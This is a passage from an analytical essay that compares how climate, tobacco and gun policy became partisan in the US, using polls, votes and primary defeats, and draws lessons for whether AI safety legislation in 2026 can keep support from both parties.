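| 2016 | Governments agree the Paris climate accord | 75% | 41% | 34 |
| 2026 | Trump wins the presidency twice | 82% | 28% | 54 |

*Climate-Change Views*, an earlier Gallup article by the sociologist Riley Dunlap, gave slightly different figures for 1997, with Republicans a point ahead of Democrats. There may have been no gap that year.

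Between 1997 and 2008, the gap between the parties grew by 30 points, 24 of them because Democrats became more convinced and only 6 because Republicans became less so. But the share of Republicans who thought the news exaggerated global warming rose from 37% to 59% over the same years, while the share of Democrats who thought so fell from 27% to 17%. Many Republicans apparently came to distrust what they heard about climate change before they stopped believing in it.

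Republican belief then dropped quickly, from 46% in 2007 to 29% in 2010. If each poll included about 300 Republicans, the margin of error on that change is about 8 points, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the drop. By 2016, Republican belief had recovered almost to its 2008 level. The gap between the parties was widest in the decade after that.

The parties are similarly far apart on other questions today. In Gallup's polling, the gap between them on whether people are the main cause of warming grew from 17 points in 2001 to 62 in 2026. NCSE's *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change* reports a 54-point gap in a 2026 Pew survey, but Pew also let people say they weren't sure or saw no solid evidence of warming. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports that Pew found 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans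 wanted the federal government to do more about climate change, and that this gap hadn't fallen below 51 points in a decade. With voters so far apart, each party has been able to undo the other's work, as Republicans did with much of the climate law that Democrats passed alone in 2022.

### The case against industry and donors

Dunlap and Skocpol both think organized opposition was the main reason Republicans turned against climate policy. They argue that carbon-intensive companies, conservative foundations and wealthy donors paid think tanks to challenge the science. The think tanks supplied arguments to politicians and conservative broadcasters, who passed them on to voters.

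Researchers have documented the first step well. Peter Jacques, Dunlap and Mark Freeman collected 141 books published between 1972 and 2005 that expressed doubt about environmental problems, and found that 130 had links to conservative think tanks. The number of such books began to rise steeply around 1990, just as Republicans in Congress became less likely to vote for environmental measures. Skocpol treats the books as a sign of a wider campaign that gave Republicans a respectable reason to do what their business allies already wanted, though she doesn't claim that legislators read them.

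The last step is easiest to see in television coverage. Fox News ran 39 climate stories in 2006 and 190 in 2007, according to research by the political scientist Frederick Mayer that Skocpol draws on. On February 2, 2007, Fox reported a major United Nations climate assessment straightforwardly, but that evening it began presenting the science as politically motivated exaggeration, and it kept doing so. Republican skepticism rose sharply in polls over the next year or so.

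But the change at Fox came too late to have started the division. In 2004, when Fox ran fewer than a dozen climate stories, 59 percent of Republicans already thought the news exaggerated global warming. Talk radio may have caused the earlier division, since Dunlap notes that hosts such as Rush Limbaugh were attacking the evidence by 1997.

The money also came less clearly from industry than people usually assume. The sociologist Robert Brulle thinks ideological donors may have mattered more than companies. He estimates that opponents of climate action spent considerably less than environmental groups did. Environmental groups spent mostly on developing solutions, while their opponents spent everything on politics and public argument. Ideological donors can be hard to separate from industry, however. The Kochs opposed regulation on principle, but their company was the country's 22nd largest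 emitter of carbon pollution in 2014, according to Senator Whitehouse's office.

This account is weakest at explaining the change among Democrats. Most of the gap between the parties up to 2008 came from Democrats' growing belief that warming had begun, which the Global Climate Coalition was not trying to encourage. Dunlap and colleagues could answer that Republicans would also have become more convinced if nobody had told them to doubt the science. That is plausible, but a poll can't show what people would have thought without the campaign.

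Skocpol cites Pew data showing that the parties moved further apart on the environment between 1987 and 2012 than on any other group of issues, so a general rise in partisanship doesn't explain the split either.

### The case against party leaders, including Democrats

Merkley and Stecula (2020) argue in *Party Cues in the News* that much of Republicans' skepticism about climate change was a reaction to hearing prominent Democrats warn about it. To test this, they combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a quarterly measure of climate skepticism from 2001 to 2014 and an annual measure from 1986 to 2014. They used software to measure what appeared in news coverage over the same periods, including statements by each party's politicians. Signals from party leaders, especially Democrats, were associated with changes in skepticism, including among Republicans.

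Merkley and Stecula also ran an experiment on party cues with 3,000 Americans, because an association over time can mislead. Democrats talk most about climate when a bill is close to passing, which is also when companies and donors spend most to stop it. Outside events can also affect both sides. *Time to Wake Up* (2021), a study of floor speeches in Congress between 1996 and 2015, found that the climate agenda followed news stories and external events. Random assignment removes these problems, but the participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, whose workers aren't representative of Americans.

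Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins built a quarterly index of public concern about climate change and found that partisan debate affected it more than the economy, the weather or news about science did. They also found that Democrats' warnings increased concern. This and the earlier finding can both be true, despite the apparent contradiction, because the index combines everyone's views. If a speech by Al Gore alarmed many Democrats and annoyed a smaller number of Republicans, overall concern would rise while the parties moved further apart. That would also help explain why Democrats' views changed so much, which the account based on industry money can't explain.

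*Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) compares conservatives' views on two subjects that many of them doubt, evolution and human-caused climate change. Conservatives who followed the news closely were more skeptical about climate change than those who didn't, but following the news made no difference to their views on evolution. This suggests that a general distrust of science doesn't fully explain their doubts about climate change. In the 1990s, before the media treated climate change as a partisan subject, politically attentive conservatives were more likely than liberals to believe scientists about it.

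Education shows the same pattern. Dunlap and colleagues found that between 2009 and 2016, 81% of Democrats with a college degree and 64% of those without one said warming had already begun. Among Republicans, the figures were 36% and 35%. Democrats with a degree were closer to the scientists' view than those without one, but Republicans with a degree were hardly any closer, probably because educated people are better at noticing what their own side believes.

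This evidence shows how voters learned their party's position, but not why Republican leaders adopted it. Republicans in Congress turned against environmental legislation in the 1990s, when their own voters hardly differed from Democrats on global warming, so they can't have been following those voters. Business lobbying, donors and a growing hostility to regulation better explain the shift. Organized opposition therefore best explains the first stage, when politicians changed their positions, and the disagreement between politicians best explains the later division among the public.

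McCain's presidential campaign was a missed chance to separate industry opposition from party division. Before the 2008 election, Dunlap wondered whether a nominee who took global warming seriously would persuade Republican voters to do the same. By March 2009, fewer Republicans believed global warming had begun. But McCain had stopped sponsoring climate bills and chosen a climate skeptic, Sarah Palin, as his running mate, so Republicans never heard a clear message from him.

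### Why Bob Inglis lost

Bob Inglis represented a safely Republican district in South Carolina. He said publicly that climate change was real and proposed a carbon tax that would pay for cuts to payroll taxes, though he voted against the 2009 cap-and-trade bill. Kiplinger's *Next Incumbent to Go* reported that he received 28% of the vote in the Republican primary on June 8, 2010, behind Trey Gowdy, a local prosecutor with Tea Party support, who received 39%. Inglis lost the runoff two weeks later, 71% to 29%.

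Inglis later listed several ways he had offended his voters. "The most enduring heresy was just saying that climate change was real," he said, in an account carried by the Society of Environmental Journalists. During the campaign, Gowdy had accused him of sending mixed signals on global warming and health care, according to Roll Call's *S.C. Lawmaker Faces Crowded GOP Primary* (2010).

Reports at the time emphasized other reasons for Inglis's defeat. Fox News' *S.C. Congressman Bob Inglis Ousted in GOP Runoff* pointed to his votes for the 2008 bank bailout and his advice to activists to turn off the broadcaster Glenn Beck, and didn't mention climate. Inglis had also opposed President Bush's decision to send more troops to Iraq. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Rep. Bob Inglis (R) of South Carolina*, Inglis said he lost because he had refused to repeat conspiracy theories about Obama.

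Inglis's vote for the bailout would probably have been enough to defeat him on its own. Gresham Barrett, another South Carolina congressman who had voted for it, lost the Republican runoff for governor on the same day by 65% to 35%, as The American Spectator's *Good-Bye, 'Bailout Bob' Inglis* noted. Barrett had no reputation for dissent on climate. Inglis did somewhat worse, but against a different opponent in a different race, so the difference is weak evidence of how many votes he lost over climate.

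Other Republicans had watched a six-term conservative lose by more than two to one after breaking with his party on climate, among other things. That September, Mike Castle of Delaware, one of the eight House Republicans who had voted for cap and trade, lost a Senate primary he had expected to win. None of the other seven lost a primary that year, so voting for the bill by no means guaranteed defeat.

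Americans for Prosperity encouraged the harsher interpretation. Its *Congressional Scorecard* counted signing the pledge toward a legislator's rating. In December 2011, its president, Tim Phillips, said that any Republican who bought into green energy did so "at your political peril," and that the danger would come in the party's conventions and primaries. DeSmog's *Timothy R. Phillips* quotes him crediting groups like his own with this influence. A lobbyist has an incentive to exaggerate such influence, but the claim could still frighten a politician who wasn't sure whether to believe it.

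### Who moved first

Primary defeats came too late to have started the division, either in Congress or among voters. By the time Inglis lost his primary, most of the congressional split was at least ten years old, and Republican belief that warming had begun had already reached its low point for the period.

| Change | Approximate dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans in Congress turn against environmental votes | 1990 to 2000 | 10 years |
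| Party gap among voters grows from about 4 to 34 points | 1997 to 2008 | 11 years |
| Remaining Republican supporters of climate action give way | 2007 to 2011 | 4 years |
| Party gap among voters grows from 34 to 54 points | 2016 to 2026 | 10 years |

The primaries quickly ended the remaining dissent among Republican politicians. Fred Upton, a Michigan congressman with a moderate record on the environment, wanted to lead the House committee that handles energy. After the 2010 elections, he renounced his earlier statements about the seriousness of climate change and joined Americans for Prosperity in suing to stop the government from regulating greenhouse gases. In Skocpol's account, reporters could hardly get Republican lawmakers to discuss global warming by 2011.

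Some politicians had retreated on climate before anyone lost an election over the issue. McCain's environmental voting score fell below that of Republican leaders in 2007, as he prepared to run for president, and Mitt Romney turned against cap and trade during the same primaries. Both men were guessing what primary voters would punish. The threat of losing a primary can therefore change how politicians act for years before it produces a defeat that outsiders notice.

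Primary voters also differ from the rest of their party. In 2016, 30% of conservative Republicans said warming's effects had begun, compared with 41% of all Republicans. Conservatives vote more reliably in primaries, so a politician could lose a primary over climate while many of the party's supporters still agreed with him. Once nearly all such politicians had gone, those supporters had few Republican politicians left to tell them that climate change was real. This probably helped widen the gap between the parties after 2016, though Trump's own hostility to climate policy is at least as likely a cause.

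### Where AI is similar and where it differs

Gallup was already asking Americans how much they worried about global warming in 1989, and in 1997 voters of both parties still gave nearly the same answers about whether it had begun. AI safety is a newer issue, and ChatGPT is four years old. Agreement among voters in 2026 is therefore to be expected even if AI safety later divides the parties as climate change did. That could also happen faster, because Democrats and Republicans dislike each other more than they did in the 1990s and party leaders have already spoken about AI safety.

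AI is more visible to people now than a warming climate was in 1997, because they use chatbots, worry about their jobs and read about data centers. In a March 2026 Gallup poll (UPI, 2026), 46% worried a great deal about the environmental effects of AI data centers, slightly more than the 44% who worried that much about climate change. But the catastrophes that AI safety laws address remain hard to picture. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) argues that people rely on signals from their party when a subject is too technical for them to judge. Frontier AI is at least as hard for them to judge as climate change is.

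Visible harm may not change many minds once an issue has become partisan. Dunlap and colleagues reviewed research on whether droughts, floods and heat waves changed people's views of climate change and found small, mixed or no effects. A serious AI accident would probably do more to unite voters if it happened before they had divided by party over AI safety.

The AI industry is divided over regulation, as businesses were over climate policy. BP, Shell and Ford had all left the Global Climate Coalition by the time it closed in 2002. In 2007, major companies joined environmental groups in the U.S. Climate Action Partnership to campaign for cap and trade. Their support still didn't win over a single Republican senator in 2010. Anthropic's support for AI safety laws may likewise matter less to Republicans than many supporters of regulation hope, especially if conservative donors and party leaders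 oppose those laws.

AI safety also has no equivalent of Al Gore, who had been a Democratic vice president and presidential candidate before his climate film came out in 2006. Conservatives could attack the climate cause by attacking him, and Fox did. Still, concern rose in both parties at first, before conservative media turned against the film's message. AI safety's best-known advocates include Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon, company executives and computer scientists. If Merkley and Stecula are right, that mixture is an advantage, and Democrats who want to make AI their party's issue could undo it.

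The clearest difference between climate policy and AI safety rules is the cost to voters. Putting a price on carbon makes fuel and electricity more expensive, at least at first, and opponents could call it a tax without much distortion. Phillips told Breslow (2012), in *Tim Phillips*, that climate legislation meant "higher taxes, lost jobs" and less freedom. The RAISE Act puts most of its duties on a handful of large developers, so few voters will notice what it costs them, and an anti-tax pledge would not cover it. Opponents argue instead that rules will help China win, a loss more distant to voters than a higher electric bill. Safety advocates would lose some of this advantage if they moved from disclosure to slowing AI development, since a slowdown could reduce jobs and investment.

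Opponents of AI regulation also haven't enforced their position in one party's primaries the way opponents of climate regulation did. Leading the Future's most expensive attack was on a Democrat. In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia won his primary after defying the White House on AI. Innovation Council Action plans a scorecard based on support for Trump's AI agenda, which is the closest equivalent to Americans for Prosperity's scorecard. If the group used it to help defeat a Republican in a 2028 primary, other Republicans might start avoiding AI safety bills, even if the candidate had lost for other reasons.

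## Tobacco and guns, two fights that ended differently

Cigarette makers spent heavily against regulation for decades, yet Republican and Democratic voters never moved far apart on smoking the way they did on guns. Most of the pressure against tobacco regulation came from companies, while much of the pressure against gun regulation came from an organized membership that saw gun ownership as part of their identity and joined the Republican coalition. The AI industry has plenty of money but no comparable membership.

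### Tobacco money leaned toward Republicans

Tobacco companies gave to both parties, and for a time their gifts to Democrats grew faster. Public Citizen's *Tobacco Money, Tobacco People Tobacco Policies* counted their soft money, meaning donations to party organizations that were exempt from the usual limits. Republicans received $448,000 in 1988 and Democrats $38,000. In the first six months of 1992, when Democrats controlled Congress, Republicans received $1.34 million and Democrats $731,000, which raised the Democratic share from 8% to 35%.

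Republicans won both chambers of Congress in 1994. Two years later, Philip Morris was the largest donor in American politics and had given 78% of its $2.7 million to Republicans, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Office Seekers Pull In Record $1.6 Billion*. Other businesses had also shifted toward the new majority, so this pattern may not be specific to tobacco. California provides better evidence. Tobacco companies there had favored whichever party held power, but in the 1997–98 elections they gave Republicans 81% of their contributions while Democrats controlled both houses, according to *Turning the Tide*, a study of the industry's influence in the state. Because Republicans were in the minority, the companies were probably supporting their allies rather than just seeking a hearing from the party in power.

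By the late 1990s, Congress had divided over tobacco along party lines. Luke and Krauss (2004), in *Where there's smoke there's money*, compared 527 members' votes on 49 tobacco-related bills from 1997 to 2000 with the money each had received from tobacco companies' political committees since 1993. Republicans voted with the industry 73% of the time and Democrats 23%. Members who had received more money were more likely to vote with the industry, even after Luke and Krauss accounted for party, state and local tobacco farming. The link was stronger among Democrats, perhaps because many Republicans would have voted that way without a donation.

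Companies also prefer to give to legislators who already agree with them, so the study can't show how many votes the money changed. Differences between states accounted for about a quarter of the variation in members' voting, and a Democrat from a tobacco state had good local reasons to protect the crop.

### Voters didn't follow

In July 2005, Gallup found that Republican voters were slightly more supportive of smoking restrictions than Democratic voters, even though Democratic representatives were much more supportive than Republican ones. The first three rows below come from Moore (2005), *Increased Support for Smoking Bans in Public Places*, and the last comes from a 2013 Gallup poll whose party figures Reason published.

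| Favor a total ban on smoking | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| In restaurants, 2005 | 53% | 62% | −9 |
| In workplaces, 2005 | 40% | 47% | −7 |
| In hotels and motels, 2005 | 33% | 41% | −8 |
| Everywhere, 2013 | 26% | 19% | 7 |

The 2005 poll covered 1,006 adults. If about a third of them belonged to each party, the margin of error on the gap between the parties would be 7 or 8 points, so Republicans may not have been stricter than Democrats. But the poll rules out a large Democratic lead.

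Republican support for a restaurant ban had risen 15 points in two years, three times the increase among Democrats. Moore thinks people's attitudes changed because state and local governments had already started to restrict smoking. If so, the rules came before much of the support for them. Religion probably also helped. Sixty-four percent of weekly churchgoers wanted smoking out of restaurants, compared with 47% of people who rarely attended. A Republican politician who defended smoking risked annoying some of the party's most loyal voters.

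Most Republican politicians didn't defend tobacco. In 1998, Senator John McCain, a Republican, proposed a bill to raise the price of cigarettes and give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power over tobacco. According to the Cook Political Report, Democrats planned to campaign on the bill by accusing Republicans of caving in to the tobacco companies, while Republicans planned to accuse Democrats of wanting higher taxes and a bigger government. The tobacco industry spent more than $65 million on lobbying that year, according to CorpWatch's *Up in Smoke*. McCain's side fell three votes short of the 60 it needed to end a filibuster.

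Republicans therefore beat a tobacco bill without telling their voters that cigarettes were harmless. In 2013, 91% of Americans told Gallup that cigarettes were a cause of lung cancer, and belief that smoking is harmful still varied little by political group. On climate change, conservative politicians and broadcasters did attack the science, and belief in the problem divided by party.

Tobacco companies tried to turn smokers into a political movement. From the 1980s, they promoted "smokers' rights" groups and funded Citizens for a Sound Economy, from which Americans for Prosperity later emerged. No mass movement followed. Smokers were an unpromising constituency, since many wanted to quit and 31% of those in the 2005 poll favored a total ban on smoking in restaurants.

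### Courts and states acted before Congress

State attorneys general had sued the tobacco companies to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. In November 1998, five months after McCain's bill failed, Philip Morris and three other companies settled with 46 states, agreeing to pay $206 billion over 25 years, as *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* describes. The companies also accepted limits on advertising, including a ban on billboards and cartoon characters.

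Attorneys general of both parties signed the settlement, which didn't need 60 votes in the Senate. Lawsuits also forced the tobacco companies to release millions of pages of internal documents showing what their executives had known and planned. Meanwhile, cities and states passed smoking bans one at a time. The industry could stop a bill in Washington, but it also had to fight in courts, states and cities.

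Preemption made some of those places harder to use. *Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) describes how the first federal cigarette law, passed in 1965, required warning labels but barred states and cities from restricting cigarette advertising. The labels also gave companies a defense in court, because smokers could no longer easily say that nobody had warned them. But Congress hadn't preempted fire safety rules for cigarettes, and states wrote them while the industry blocked federal action.

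### Why Philip Morris wanted a law and its rivals didn't

In June 2009, Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco with the support of Philip Morris, the country's largest cigarette company. The company had favored some form of federal regulation for more than eight years, although the Washington Times (2009) called its support unexpected. In 2004, the House had rejected a bill that the company backed, according to the University of California, San Francisco (2005).

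R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard thought their rival Philip Morris supported FDA regulation out of self-interest. They argued that restrictions on new products would lock in Philip Morris's market share, as MPR News' *Senate votes to allow FDA to regulate tobacco* (2009) reported. Altria, the parent of Philip Morris, said it wanted all manufacturers to meet the same high standards (CSP Daily News' *Obama Bound*).

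Glantz and colleagues agree that a market leader benefits from a law that keeps things as they are, but they found other motives in Philip Morris's documents. In 1996, the company began an 11-year plan called Project Sunrise to repair its reputation and keep its political influence. A company legal paper from 1998 suggested that regulation would make the government responsible for informing smokers of the risks, which could protect manufacturers from lawsuits. The company's market research found that 63% of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe cigarettes can be safe.

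The law reflects the bargain. It banned most flavors in cigarettes and let the FDA regulate marketing and ingredients, including by requiring lower nicotine. But the FDA couldn't ban cigarettes or remove all the nicotine, menthol stayed legal for the time being, and companies could keep selling most existing products without approval. States could no longer set their own product standards, though they regained some power over advertising and kept wide control over sales and smoking in public.

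In April 2009, House Democrats voted for the bill 228 to 8, while Republicans voted against it 104 to 70, according to ProPublica's *House Vote 187*. Support was 96.6% among Democrats and 40.2% among Republicans, a gap of about 56 points. The Senate was less divided and passed the bill 79 to 17. Kay Hagan of North Carolina was the only Democrat to vote no, as CSP Daily News' *Tobacco Control Coming* reported. Even if all the other Democrats and their allies voted yes, more than half of the chamber's 40 Republicans must have joined them to reach 79 votes. Richard Burr, the Republican who led the opposition, was also from North Carolina, where Reynolds and Lorillard were based (PBS's *Senate votes to give regulators new powers over tobacco*).

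How many votes the industry's split changed is hard to say. Philip Morris's support wasn't enough to get a bill passed in 2004, and by 2009 Democrats had won large majorities and Barack Obama had replaced George W. Bush, whose administration had resisted earlier bills. But the split gave Republicans a business reason to vote yes. A senator who wanted to regulate cigarettes could point out that the largest manufacturer also wanted regulation, and dismiss the other companies' complaints as a quarrel over market share.

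The split also divided the companies' opponents. PR Watch's *The Untold Story of How & Why Philip Morris is Pushing*, from a group critical of corporate lobbying, argues that Philip Morris intended this. According to the Los Angeles Times' *FDA set to get tobacco powers*, Matthew Myers of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids called the bill the strongest tobacco measure Congress had ever passed. Glantz and colleagues thought its supporters had conceded too much. The supporters had negotiated the terms when Republicans seemed likely to govern for years, and they didn't reopen them after the 2008 election. Both sides could be right, since a much stronger bill might have lost some of the Republicans who voted for this one.

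Tobacco could still become more partisan, since a settled issue can apparently gain a new partisan champion when the product changes. Companies now make much of their profit from newer products such as nicotine pouches, and Trump campaigned in 2024 on having "saved" flavored vaping. KFF Health News' *Trump Bought Tobacco Stocks and Raked In Industry Donations* reports that the industry has given more than $20 million since late 2023 to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports him. His FDA has also eased its rules.

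### How the NRA became a Republican ally

Gun control didn't begin as a partisan issue. In 1967, California banned people from carrying loaded guns in public without a permit, mainly to disarm the Black Panthers. Legislators of both parties voted for the ban, and the state's Republican governor, Ronald Reagan, signed it. The National Rifle Association (NRA) still favored some gun control at the time, according to Salon (2026).

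Many of the voters who most disliked gun control were Democrats. Roll Call's *Why the Gun Issue Has Shifted (It’s Not What You Think)* (2018) places them in union towns in Pennsylvania, Minnesota's Iron Range and other working-class areas. They had joined the party over wages and labor rights. As abortion, school prayer, civil rights and guns became more important from the late 1960s, many of them moved to the Republicans. Some of the party gap on guns therefore came from people who switched parties without changing their views on guns.

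In the mid-1970s, the NRA's leaders planned to move its headquarters from Washington to Colorado and concentrate on sport and conservation. Members who wanted a political organization took control at the 1977 annual meeting in Cincinnati. In 1980, the NRA endorsed Reagan, the first presidential candidate it had ever endorsed. In *The Party-Group Alignment of the NRA and the GOP*, the political scientist Matthew Lacombe dates the start of the NRA's alliance with the Republican Party to the 1960s. He argues that the NRA had already given gun owners a shared identity and political outlook, which made them attractive to conservative politicians.

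The alliance fits the theory of another political scientist, David Karol, who sees parties as coalitions of groups that care intensely about particular issues. A party may change its position because a group already in its coalition has changed its mind, because it wants to bring in a new group, or because its politicians are experimenting with an issue that isn't a priority for any group in the coalition. Guns are a clear case of a party bringing in a new group. Karol also shows that much of a party's shift comes from politicians who change their positions while in office. Reagan had signed a gun control law 13 years before he accepted the NRA's support.

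### Gun ownership as an identity

To learn how a minority of gun owners became so active, Lacombe read 422 editorials on gun control published from 1930 to 2008 in *American Rifleman*, the NRA's magazine. Eighty percent of them promoted a group identity, according to the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research. The editorials described gun owners as "law-abiding," "peaceable" and "patriotic." He also read more than 3,200 letters in four newspapers to learn how ordinary people wrote about guns.

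A later editorial against checks on gun show sales used the same method. Wayne LaPierre, the NRA's longtime leader, called the buyers "peaceable Americans" and the other side "our enemies," the Columbia Journalism Review reported. He then asked readers to contact their members of Congress. In Good Authority's *This is how the NRA politically weaponized its membership*, Lacombe explains that this worked because people who think of gun ownership as a way of life see a new form or a waiting period as an attack on people like them.

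Editorials show only what the NRA wanted its members to feel, so Lacombe, Howat and colleagues measured gun owner identity directly in a survey. People with a stronger identity cared more about gun policy, opposed restrictions more and were more likely to act on their views, whether or not they owned a gun, which shows that identifying with a product is different from owning it. Contact with the NRA and social activities involving guns both predicted a stronger identity. The survey can't establish which came first, since people who already saw themselves this way had more reason to join.

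Some conservatives saw guns as a way to recruit Republicans. Grover Norquist, an anti-tax campaigner and NRA board member, argued that letting more people carry concealed weapons would make them more likely to join "his team," according to The Nation's *NRA Board Member Explains Advocacy*. The same article notes that the gun industry provides a significant part of the NRA's budget. The membership and the industry therefore weren't wholly separate, though only members could write letters and vote.

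NRA members could also discipline gun companies. In March 2000, the gunmaker Smith & Wesson made a deal with the Clinton administration to add safety locks and control how dealers sold its guns. The NRA denounced the deal, gun owners boycotted the company, and its British parent sold it the next year for a small fraction of what it had paid. Smith & Wesson couldn't break with its industry and keep its customers, as Philip Morris could, because many of those customers cared more than the company did about resisting regulation.

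### The 1994 ban and a growing party gap

In May 1994, the House voted 216 to 214 to ban the manufacture and sale of many semiautomatic weapons, and the ban became part of that year's crime law. Democrats then lost 54 House seats and their majority. President Clinton wrote that the NRA had beaten two of the most senior Democrats, House Speaker Tom Foley and Jack Brooks, and that both men had warned him. According to the Brennan Center for Justice, this election gave rise to an "Iron Law" that only legislators with safe seats could dare to cross the NRA.

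The claim that gun control cost Democrats seats in 1994 was less certain than it sounded. Clinton's failed health plan was also unpopular that year, and Democrats lost many seats for reasons unrelated to guns. But politicians acted on the explanation that frightened them, as they later did with Bob Inglis and climate change. The assault weapons ban expired in 2004, and Congress didn't renew it.

By the time the House voted on a new ban in July 2022, almost nobody crossed party lines. The Senate never passed that bill.

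| House vote to ban many semiautomatic weapons | Democrats in favor | Republicans in favor | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 177 of 254 (70%) | 38 of 175 (22%) | 48 |
| 2022 | 215 of 220 (98%) | 2 of 210 (1%) | 97 |

Voters divided too. In Pew's polls, the share of Republicans who thought protecting gun rights was more important than controlling gun ownership rose from roughly four in ten in 2000 to nearly eight in ten in 2017, while the share of Democrats who thought so stayed at about two in ten. On climate change, by contrast, most of the early shift in opinion came from Democrats.

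### Why background checks stalled

Even after all this sorting, most voters in both parties support wider background checks. Since 1994, federal law has required licensed dealers to check whether a buyer has a disqualifying record, but most private sellers don't have to. In 2021, 92% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans told Pew that checks should also be required for private sales and at gun shows. In April 2013, four months after a gunman murdered 20 children at a school in Connecticut, a bill to cover gun shows and online sales won 54 of the 60 Senate votes it needed, including only four from Republicans.

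Part of the explanation is that the opponents cared more. Suppose 80% of a state's voters favor wider checks and 20% oppose them. If 2% of the supporters and 15% of the opponents would desert a senator who voted the wrong way, then:

Voting against the checks loses 0.80 × 0.02 = 1.6% of voters

Voting for the checks loses 0.20 × 0.15 = 3% of voters

A senator who sides with the 80% therefore loses nearly twice as many votes. These numbers are invented, but Lacombe's evidence about activism suggests the real imbalance is in the same direction. The imbalance would be larger in a Republican primary, where gun owners make up more of the electorate.

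Polls may also have exaggerated support for wider background checks. When Washington State voted on them in 2014, 59% were in favor. In 2016, a similar measure barely passed in Nevada and lost in Maine with 48%. Many people who liked the idea in a poll apparently voted against it after opponents explained how it would affect someone lending a rifle to a friend. No state has held a similar vote on AI testing and off switches, and support for them could shrink in the same way.

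Congress passed a gun law in 2022, after a gunman killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, and another killed 21 at a school in Uvalde, Texas, ten days later. Senator Chris Murphy, the Democrat who later accused the AI industry of controlling the White House, negotiated it with John Cornyn, a Texas Republican. They left out universal background checks and any weapons ban. The law added checks of juvenile records for buyers under 21, helped states pay for programs that take guns from dangerous people, made gun trafficking a federal crime and provided billions for mental health and schools.

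Fifteen Republican senators, including their leader, Mitch McConnell, voted for the 2022 Bipartisan Safer Communities Act, which the NRA opposed. Only two of the 15 faced voters that November. The NRA was also weaker than it had been. Rockefeller Institute of Government's *The Changing Electoral Dynamics of Guns* describes a legal challenge from New York State, costly infighting, and falling membership and revenue. In the House, where every member was up for election, 14 Republicans supported the law, about one in 15. Two massacres, McConnell's approval and the bill's narrow scope were enough to get it passed, but they didn't reduce the gap between the parties on guns.

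### What AI shares with each

| | Tobacco | Guns | AI safety in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the cost of rules | Companies, and smokers through taxes and bans | Tens of millions of gun owners | Mostly a few large developers |
| Political identity among users | Companies tried to build one and failed | Strong | No sign of one |
| Place in party coalitions | Companies leaned Republican, but so did many churchgoers who disliked smoking | Gun-rights groups are Republican allies | Companies disagree; some investors are close to Trump |
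| Routes to regulation outside Congress | Lawsuits, states, cities and later the FDA | States, within limits set by courts | States, though Trump is trying to override their laws |

AI is closer to tobacco than to guns in the first two rows. A law like the RAISE Act imposes no requirements on people who use a chatbot, so they have little reason to organize against it. AI use also differs little by party, and few people seem to consider using ChatGPT part of their identity. The AI industry is also divided, as the tobacco industry was.

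The last row matters because the gun lobby closed off several routes that had worked against tobacco. In 2005, Congress barred most lawsuits against gunmakers over crimes committed with their products. The Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that individuals have a constitutional right to own guns, and in 2022 it struck down New York's limits on carrying them. State AI laws face a similar threat from preemption. If Congress or the courts removed them, the AI fight would depend much more on Washington, where party leaders have the most control.

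The comparison with tobacco is weak on evidence of harm. Cigarettes had killed enormous numbers of people before the states sued, and doctors could count the deaths. AI safety laws are meant to prevent catastrophes that haven't happened, so attorneys general have no medical bills to recover, and voters have no everyday experience of the harm to keep both parties in agreement. Tobacco regulation was also slow, with Congress acting 45 years after the Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking, and few people who worry about advanced AI think they have that long.

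Rivals accused both Philip Morris and Anthropic of wanting rules that would protect a leading position, and the commercial motive may be similar. But Philip Morris turned to regulation after heavy losses in court, and a federal judge found in 2006 that it and other companies had deceived the public about smoking for decades. Nothing comparable explains Anthropic's support for regulation. The campaigners are a more useful comparison. Anti-smoking groups disagreed over whether a law that suited a large company was worth having, and AI safety groups already disagree in a similar way over the FRONTIER Act.

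Leading the Future is also a poor equivalent of the NRA because it has no members. The NRA could tell its members that a candidate was bad on guns and expect some of them to vote accordingly. Leading the Future can frighten politicians, but it has no obvious way to make opposition to AI rules part of being a Republican.

The residents who organize against data centers are the closest thing AI politics has to the gun movement, although they oppose the industry. They won nearly every local vote in November, and like gun owners, they have a direct stake and turn up to vote. If the Democratic Party absorbed these groups as Republicans absorbed the NRA, AI could divide voters by party even if the industry never persuaded anyone, but many of these residents are currently Republicans.

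## Whether lasting AI safety law needs both parties

From January 2027, Democrats will need four Republican senators to get an AI safety bill past a filibuster, but about 40 Republicans across both chambers to override a veto. Votes from both parties would help such a law survive a later change of power, though they wouldn't guarantee it. Some laws that one party passed alone have lasted because too many people would have noticed losing them, but AI safety rules mostly lack that protection.

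### Waiting for Republicans or acting without them

Some supporters of AI rules think a law needs Republican votes, even if winning them means weakening it. Democrats won't control Congress forever, and a Republican majority whose members all opposed a law has little reason to keep it. It can repeal the law, cut the budget of the office that enforces it, or confirm officials who don't want to enforce it. Companies may also put off building serious safety programs if they expect the rules to disappear. On this view, Republican votes are worth giving up some state laws or accepting audits without the power to stop a release.

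Others think the most reluctant Republicans would decide what a bipartisan law contains, and that it would last because it would do too little to be worth repealing. They want a party with large majorities to pass the strongest bill it can, in the hope that opponents will come to support the law after living under it. Something like this seems to have happened with smoking bans, which became more popular with Republicans after states and cities adopted them.

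Waiting is also riskier if AI is improving quickly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as it had been before October 2025. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to the company's use of AI in its own research. A law that took ten years to win broad support could pass long after the arrival of the systems it was meant to control.

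### What happens to laws after they pass

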